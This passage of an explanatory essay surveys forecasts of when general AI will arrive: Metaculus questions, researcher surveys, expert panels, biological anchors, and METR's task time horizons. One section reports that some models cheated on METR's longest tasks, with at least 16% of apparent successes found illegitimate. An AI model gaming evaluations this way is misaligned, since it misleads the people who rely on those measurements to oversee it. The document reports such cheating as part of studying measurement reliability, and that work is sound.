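Old forecasts are another weakness, though they matter little for question 3479. Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. For this question that is 18 years, so a guess from 2020 could stand until 2038. The recency weights make such a guess almost irrelevant when there are so many forecasters, but old guesses can distort a question with few. The question about learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in 30 minutes had 61 forecasters in August 2025, only three more than the previous December. A quarter of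 its probability was on dates before 27 March 2025, which had passed five months earlier. Some of those forecasters may have thought that a system had already succeeded without anyone noticing, but more likely, most of them hadn't come back to update.

Many forecasters seem not to have taken in the criteria for weak general AI, though it is impossible to say how many have read them. In October 2025 the median date for weak general AI was October 2027, while Metaculus showed May 2029 for an AI passing "a long, informed, adversarial Turing test". The longer test may well be harder, but the site's administrators also require well-informed, adversarial judges for weak general AI, and that system has to pass three other tests as well. Forecasters still expected it 19 months earlier, which suggests that many were imagining a much easier conversation.

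The discussion tools on the question's page don't inspire confidence either. Users can propose "key factors" that would make the date earlier or later, and others vote on their strength. In October 2025, an AI enrolling at an art university in Vienna had 22 votes as a reason for a later date. Reliable AI agents with published test results had one vote, and export controls on chips had none.

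## What dates do AI researchers and expert panels give?

AI researchers and invited expert panels mostly give median dates near 2050 for human-level AI, while the Metaculus crowd expects weak general AI in 2027. Much of the gap comes from the difference in milestones. The researchers and panels mostly forecast when machines will beat people at every task, or at nearly all office work, which is far harder than passing the four tests in the Metaculus question. Only one of the surveys, a 2022 forecasting tournament, used a milestone close to weak general AI, and its participants still gave much later dates than the Metaculus crowd.

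### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. All four rounds surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. The first three had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth and latest round.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey round, in which about 15% of invited researchers took part. The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast, which assumed that science continues without major disruption, gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

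The 50% date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, going from 2061 to 2060, but in the 2023 round it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* takes the change as a sign that ChatGPT surprised researchers as much as everyone else.

These dates depend on a good deal of processing. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which the chance of the milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then average the curves. The average can differ from what nearly every respondent thinks. If nine researchers thought the milestone impossible by 2027 and one was certain it would happen by then, the average would be 10%. The real answers were nearly as scattered. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024)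 pooled two versions of the question and found that the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked some respondents instead when every occupation would be fully automatable. In 2023 their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. In 2022 the gap was larger, with 2164 for occupations and 2060 for tasks. The gap goes back to the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on that survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for the full automation of labour, compared with a combined forecast of 45 years for every task.

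The answers about tasks and occupations are inconsistent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines had surpassed them at everything. That explanation works only if many respondents forgot their instructions, because AI Impacts had told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, and to consider whether automation was feasible rather than whether anyone would adopt it.

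The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may have led them to give a later date, whereas the phrase "every task" brings no particular job to mind. This is a guess, though, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

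Another pair of answers has the same problem. The median respondent in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, while the combined forecast gave machines about a 25% chance of beating people at every task by then. Every task includes those of an AI researcher, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Comparing a median answer with an average of curves could explain some of the gap, but its fivefold size suggests that many respondents hadn't thought through how the milestones relate.

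In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some people named the year by which the chance of arrival would reach a given level, while others gave the chance of arrival within a given number of years. People tend to give later dates when asked the second way.

Adamczewski handles the conflict between the answers on tasks and on occupations by weighting the two questions equally. In his analysis, the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The same survey can therefore support the headline "even odds by 2047" or "one chance in five by 2048". The first is much better known, but it is best treated as the early end of what these researchers said.

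AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its researcher survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with a subtitle describing advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, highlights the median respondent's forecast that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. However, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. The survey answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they reflect what researchers thought before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

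### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. According to the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute surveys panel members every month about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. At launch, the panel had more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and a sample of the American public.

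The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

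A single profession that is hard to automate could therefore delay the date for years. A system that passed the four Metaculus tests might not meet this standard in any occupation. A footnote to the same announcement instead describes the milestone as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of performance but covers fewer jobs.

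The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers every figure:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
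|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, probably around 2057. This estimate is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" still overstates what the panel said. The table also shows a one-in-five chance of a very capable and fairly cheap system within 13 years.

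### When will most panelists agree?

The institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen. Asking about agreement, rather than directly about when AGI will exist, avoids the need for an official test, which would be hard to design for every office job in the economy.

Experts will probably take time to agree that a system qualifies. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040, but thinks experts will spend four years arguing about whether it really outperforms lawyers and accountants, should answer 2044. The delay could be long, since respected scientists already disagree about whether today's models are AGI. Requiring the system to be on sale adds further delay, because a company could use it internally for months before releasing it.

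The wording could also move the date earlier, because people might get used to calling very good systems AGI and vote yes before any system has met the standard in every occupation. But with such a detailed definition, a late vote seems more likely than an early one.

The institute plans to run LEAP only until 2028, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical and nobody will score the answers against it. If an AI system caused a catastrophe soon after it was built, there might also be no panel left to vote, and a forecaster who took the question's wording literally would have to count that as AGI not arriving. The dates are therefore least informative about catastrophes, which people concerned with alignment most want to prevent.

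### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

An earlier LEAP question also relied on panelists' future opinions, and the institute had to correct how it reported the answers. In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

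The institute first published these figures as probabilities, which made it seem that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that the figures were expected shares of the panel's votes, not probabilities. A panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, since people judge the same facts differently. That panelist should answer 25% for the rapid scenario, even though they give it a 0% probability of being the best description. Expected vote shares equal probabilities only if the panel would be unanimous whatever happened.

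By early December the institute had changed its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction was right, and it matters because the original version was easy to quote as a number about AI in 2030. The 80% in the eighth wave doesn't have the same fault, because the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree, which is a yes-or-no outcome.

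Critics also thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and some modern homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view. One of the report's authors replied that they could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

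The reply is correct about the wording. But survey respondents often take the middle option as the normal one, and the moderate scenario got the remaining 49% of the expected votes. If the institute had added a scenario with almost no progress, some of those votes would probably have moved to other scenarios.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows the closest comparison with forecasts of weak general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various catastrophic risks. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts.

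One question concerned a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play. Another asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians, with 90% intervals for the first question:

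| Group | Date of the four-part system | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Few people answered these questions. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts gave dates for the four-part system, and only five AI specialists answered the question about Bostrom.

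80,000 Hours describes the four-part system as the one in Metaculus's "general AI" question, but the tournament had replaced that question's robot with the Atari game. This made the tournament's system harder to achieve than weak general AI and probably easier than Metaculus's general AI. On 31 October 2022, the day the tournament forecasts closed, Metaculus showed medians of 2028 for weak general AI and 2040 for general AI. A forecaster who shared the Metaculus crowd's views should have put the tournament's system between those dates. The experts gave 2046 and the superforecasters gave 2060, both later than that range, so the two groups disagreed with Metaculus about AI itself.

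The superforecasters as a group also don't seem to have had a settled view of when AGI would come. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, and their median was 13%. They may have expected Bostrom to accept something much weaker, and more of them answered the later survey, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

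ChatGPT appeared a month after the forecasts closed. Since then, superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than experts have. Their median date was 14 years later than the experts' in the tournament, but three years earlier in LEAP's 2026 survey. The milestones and most of the experts were different, so the dates themselves aren't comparable, but the change in which group gave the earlier date is still notable. LEAP participants also predicted how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

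### Who answers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues found that most kinds of researchers responded at similar rates, which suggests that factors like seniority didn't skew the sample much, but people with strong opinions about AGI may still have been more likely to reply. Researchers also aren't necessarily good forecasters. 80,000 Hours notes that a researcher can build a career on one type of algorithm without thinking much about trends across the field.

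Superforecasters, by contrast, have good forecasting records, but in 2022 many knew little about AI. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with excellent records who had followed AI closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. It counted a system as AGI if it could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030.

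Forecasting skill can't explain such a large difference, though familiarity with AI might. But ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and the milestones differed. Samotsvety's members had also chosen to study AI because they already thought it important, so it is hard to separate the effect of their knowledge from that of their earlier belief.

The leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, estimating five to ten years in August 2025. All three have money to raise and products to sell, and none of them defined their terms as exactly as LEAP did. But they also see new models months before anyone else, and Todd finds that their near-term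 predictions have been more accurate than those of researchers or superforecasters. Their dates deserve some weight, though probably with a few years added.

The evidence that ordinary company staff disagree with academics is less clear. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. But the LEAP data from the same summer show little difference between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

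The two findings are compatible. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at a leading AI company, so the panel could easily miss a view common inside those companies. The questions also differed. LEAP's comparisons covered topics such as electricity use and the share of working hours that involve AI, while Field and colleagues asked what would happen if AI took over AI research. People can agree about adoption over the next few years and still disagree about the effects of automating AI research, and their dates for AGI depend heavily on what they think those effects would be.

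## How do trends in compute and task length yield dates?

Forecasters can extend a trend instead of relying on opinion. They pick a quantity that grows steadily, decide how large it must be for the milestone, and calculate when it will reach that level. They have mostly used the computation that goes into training AI models and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The growth rate comes from data, but the required level is largely a judgment, and much of the disagreement is about that level.

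### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would have to be much more capable than weak general AI. Nobody knew how much computation training it would take, so Cotra estimated the amount from biological quantities, which she called anchors.

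The lowest estimate is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 in about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations. The highest estimate, about 10^41, is the computation of all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans. The other four fall in between. One assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The remaining three assume a model that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and differ in how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did, from seconds to years. Training takes more computation when feedback is slower.

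Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles about every two years, up to a limit of around 1% of American GDP. Until spending reaches that limit, these trends together double effective computation about 1.3 times a year, or multiply it by ten every 2.6 years. Each anchor's date is when affordable computation first exceeds the amount that anchor requires. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and got a median date of about 2050.

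In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she now required less of the AI. She thought one that could automate AI research would be enough, because it could quickly bring about the rest. She also thought developers might be able to train it on fairly short tasks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a pessimist about AI, objected in a 2021 essay that the anchors don't constrain the forecast. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to what the other needs. A better algorithm could cut the requirement by a factor of a million, and nobody can predict when someone will find it. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 and arrived at a date of about 2010.

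Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors as a way of bounding the date. If evolution produced human intelligence with 10^41 operations, a developer with that much computation could probably do it too, so transformative AI is unlikely to arrive much later than the date when that much is available. This is a reasonable argument for an outer limit, but not for the median. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and at Cotra's growth rates each factor of a thousand moves the date by almost eight years, so the median depends mostly on how she weighted the anchors. She revised it between 2020 and 2022 even though the biological quantities hadn't changed. The lowest anchor, based on a human lifetime, has also turned out to be too low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 20 times that much computation, yet it didn't produce transformative AI.

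### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI can do instead of comparing it with brains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI completes at a given success rate.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and each task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Each AI then attempted every task about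 eight times.

An AI usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve of this form, where *t* is the task's length and *h* and *β* describe the model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, *β* is about 0.86, and the model succeeds on 88% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figures because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

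*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. On this curve, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, so models fail on short tasks more often than the curve predicts.

A horizon of two hours refers to the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

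The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On the fitted line, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

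### The later measurements

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The change in tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The trend line since 2023 became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose.

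In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists, from METR's data file, a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours (confidence interval 8.5 to 55) and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7). METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a newer suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

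| Source of the estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR's data file, read by Metavert in October 2026 | since 2023 | 129 days |
| METR's November 2026 update, relayed by Faisal | recent leading models | about 110 days |

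So the seven-month figure that people often quote describes the whole period since 2019, and every estimate for recent years is much faster.

### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster chooses a target task length, counts the doublings needed to reach it, and multiplies by the doubling time. For example, going from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 to 167 hours, the number of working hours in a month, is a 54-fold increase, or 5.75 doublings. That takes 23 months, until April 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, and 40 months, until September 2029, if it doubles every seven.

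The November update allows a later but rougher starting point. GPT-6 Astra was out by early September 2026, and its task horizon of a working week is about 40 hours. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for that horizon, but METR's headline figures are normally for 50%. For the models Metavert lists, the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% one, which would put Astra's 80% horizon at four to ten hours. The fast pace below is one doubling every four months for the May figure and every 3.6 months for the September ones. The slow pace is one doubling every seven months for all of them.

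| Starting point | Doublings to a work-month | Fast pace | Slow pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours, September 2026 | 4.1 to 5.4 | November 2027 to April 2028 | January to October 2029 |
| 50% horizon of 40 hours, September 2026 | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |

The date depends as much on the success rate as on the pace of growth. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected the 50% horizon to reach one month of work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. On the newer figures, it would reach that length before mid-2028 even at the slow pace.

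Errors in the starting point have a limited effect on the date because each doubling takes only months. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon spans a factor of four, which is about two doublings, or eight months at the fast pace. A tenfold error would move the date by 13 months at the fast pace and 23 months at the slow one.

Cotra now uses this kind of trend too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she writes that the best 50% horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, and that the long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because the recent, faster pace might continue, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. A model released two and a half months after the previous best model then reached about 12 hours, which persuaded her that her guess was too low.

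### Clean tasks and messy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can mark the results. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks. If that holds generally, messiness makes the forecast date later but doesn't stop the trend.

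Data from inside AI companies suggest that the delay could be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

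A task length of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 9.3 times to reach a work-month. That would happen in November 2029 if it doubled every four months, or in March 2032 if it doubled every seven. These dates are about one and a half to two and a half years later than those from METR's May figure.

Some of the gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times predicted. If OpenAI measured its tasks by the time its experienced staff would need, familiarity alone could explain a factor of 5 to 18 in the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 unexplained. But an employer comparing the AI with its experienced staff would care about the full gap.

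Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If real work has a longer doubling time, the delay keeps growing. But four months is a short period, and staff tend to give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Nobody has a long data series for messy work comparable to METR's.

There is also direct evidence that judgment lags behind. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and Faisal reports that its staff found none of them good enough. They rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. So an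 AI can have a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks and still be a poor substitute for a colleague.

### Too few long tasks

The long end of METR's curve depends on very little data. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take a person 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated.

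*How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning projects, which AI companies train on for their own reasons. A rising horizon may therefore partly reflect practice at those kinds of task.

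Cheating makes the longest tasks even harder to score. According to Metavert, METR found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest and lowest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at the fast pace. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

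The doubling time is much more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and for failed human attempts. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. One untested possibility is that METR's more skilled professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and mean that the true trend is steeper.

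Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find an error that depends on task length. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes, then compared that difficulty with the time humans take. Difficulty rises steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

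This casts some doubt on the fast doubling times since 2023, because GPT-4 started at under four minutes and its successors crossed that easy stretch. But horizons have grown just as quickly beyond that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes in the January suite, and Mythos Preview reached about 17.4 hours in April 2026. That is 4.1 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. This rate is based on only two points, and the second is outside METR's reliable range, but the easy stretch can't explain the recent speed.

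METR's November suite includes much longer tasks, which should raise the limit on the task lengths it can measure. Most of its human completion times are also estimates, so how long the tasks take people remains uncertain.

### Which horizon is long enough?

Extrapolating the trend in task length predicts when AI will be able to complete tasks of a given length. To get a date for AGI, forecasters must also choose the task length that corresponds to AGI, and the one-month target is popular mainly because it is a round number.

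If task length keeps growing at a steady exponential rate, the choice of required length moves the date by years rather than decades. A work-year is 3.6 doublings longer than a work-month, which adds 14 months at the fast pace and 25 at the slow one. It is harder to know whether any length is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used METR's trend in their AI Futures Model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They are also unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to one.

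The time a task takes can also be a poor measure of its difficulty. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Discovering the laws of electromagnetism took a very long time, but for reasons that have little to do with the hours worked. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* expresses doubt that such different kinds of difficulty can be measured in the same unit.

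METR restricts the claim to software and related work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field that lags software by a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years if horizons double every four months and almost four years if they double every seven. AGI requires skilled performance at nearly all cognitive work, so its date would depend on the slowest fields.

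The connection to weak general AI is even weaker, because a long time horizon on software tasks does not directly show whether a model can pass an expert Turing test or time a jump in an Atari game.

### Exponential or faster growth?

The dates above assume a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last, because longer projects reuse the same skills. A person who can plan and finish a four-month project can usually manage an eight-month one, whereas moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require learning something new.

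Even a small acceleration eventually makes a large difference. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the 80% horizon then reaches a work-month in about 18 months, in November 2027, only five months earlier than with a constant doubling time. With a constant doubling time the horizon always stays finite, but here all the doublings together take only 40 months (4 / 0.1), so by September 2029 the horizon would be infinite, meaning that no task would be too long.

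METR tested this kind of curve on the models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. Later data seem to favour acceleration more. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is about 110. However, a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would produce similar numbers. Lifland and colleagues say people disagree strongly on this point and so reach vastly different dates.

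Growth could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which AI companies had been scaling up from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of their computing budgets, it can only grow as fast as those budgets, so the essay predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time in METR's November update shows no sign of this yet. But the trend depends on chips and spending, and a line fitted to task length by release date includes neither, so it can't show what would happen if they stopped growing.

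### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't use how long tasks take humans. It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each AI. In the underlying statistical model, each AI has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. The predicted score is high when ability is well above difficulty. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores.

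This allows comparisons between models that never took a useful test in common. A benchmark that was hard for GPT-4 may be trivial for GPT-6 Astra, but models released in between have scores on both old and new benchmarks, and those scores link the two models. The index also covers mathematics, science and other subjects, so a gap in METR's software suite affects it less.

But the score is hard to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 170 means only that a model is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody knows what score would amount to AGI. The two models at the top of the index in November 2026 were among the six that did not meet Epoch AI's employee standard.

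The index is better for measuring the speed of progress. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models' scores had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, which agrees with METR's finding that progress sped up around then. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade.

Forecasters usually get a date from the index by converting it into a time horizon, using models that have both an index score and a measured horizon. The conversion is risky beyond the range where METR has good measurements. Naam cites a conversion that gives the leading model of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's November results suggest roughly four to ten hours for GPT-6 Astra, so either the leading model was far more reliable than Astra or the conversion was several times too high. Naam uses the 26.7-hour figure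 to claim that the trend overstates OpenAI's real-world horizon by a factor of 133, so his comparison of matched models, which gives a factor of 33, is safer.

METR also used ECI scores to measure progress at Anthropic, and found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably in large part because AI is now doing some of the research (as reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

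## How does AI's speeding up of AI research shorten the forecasts?

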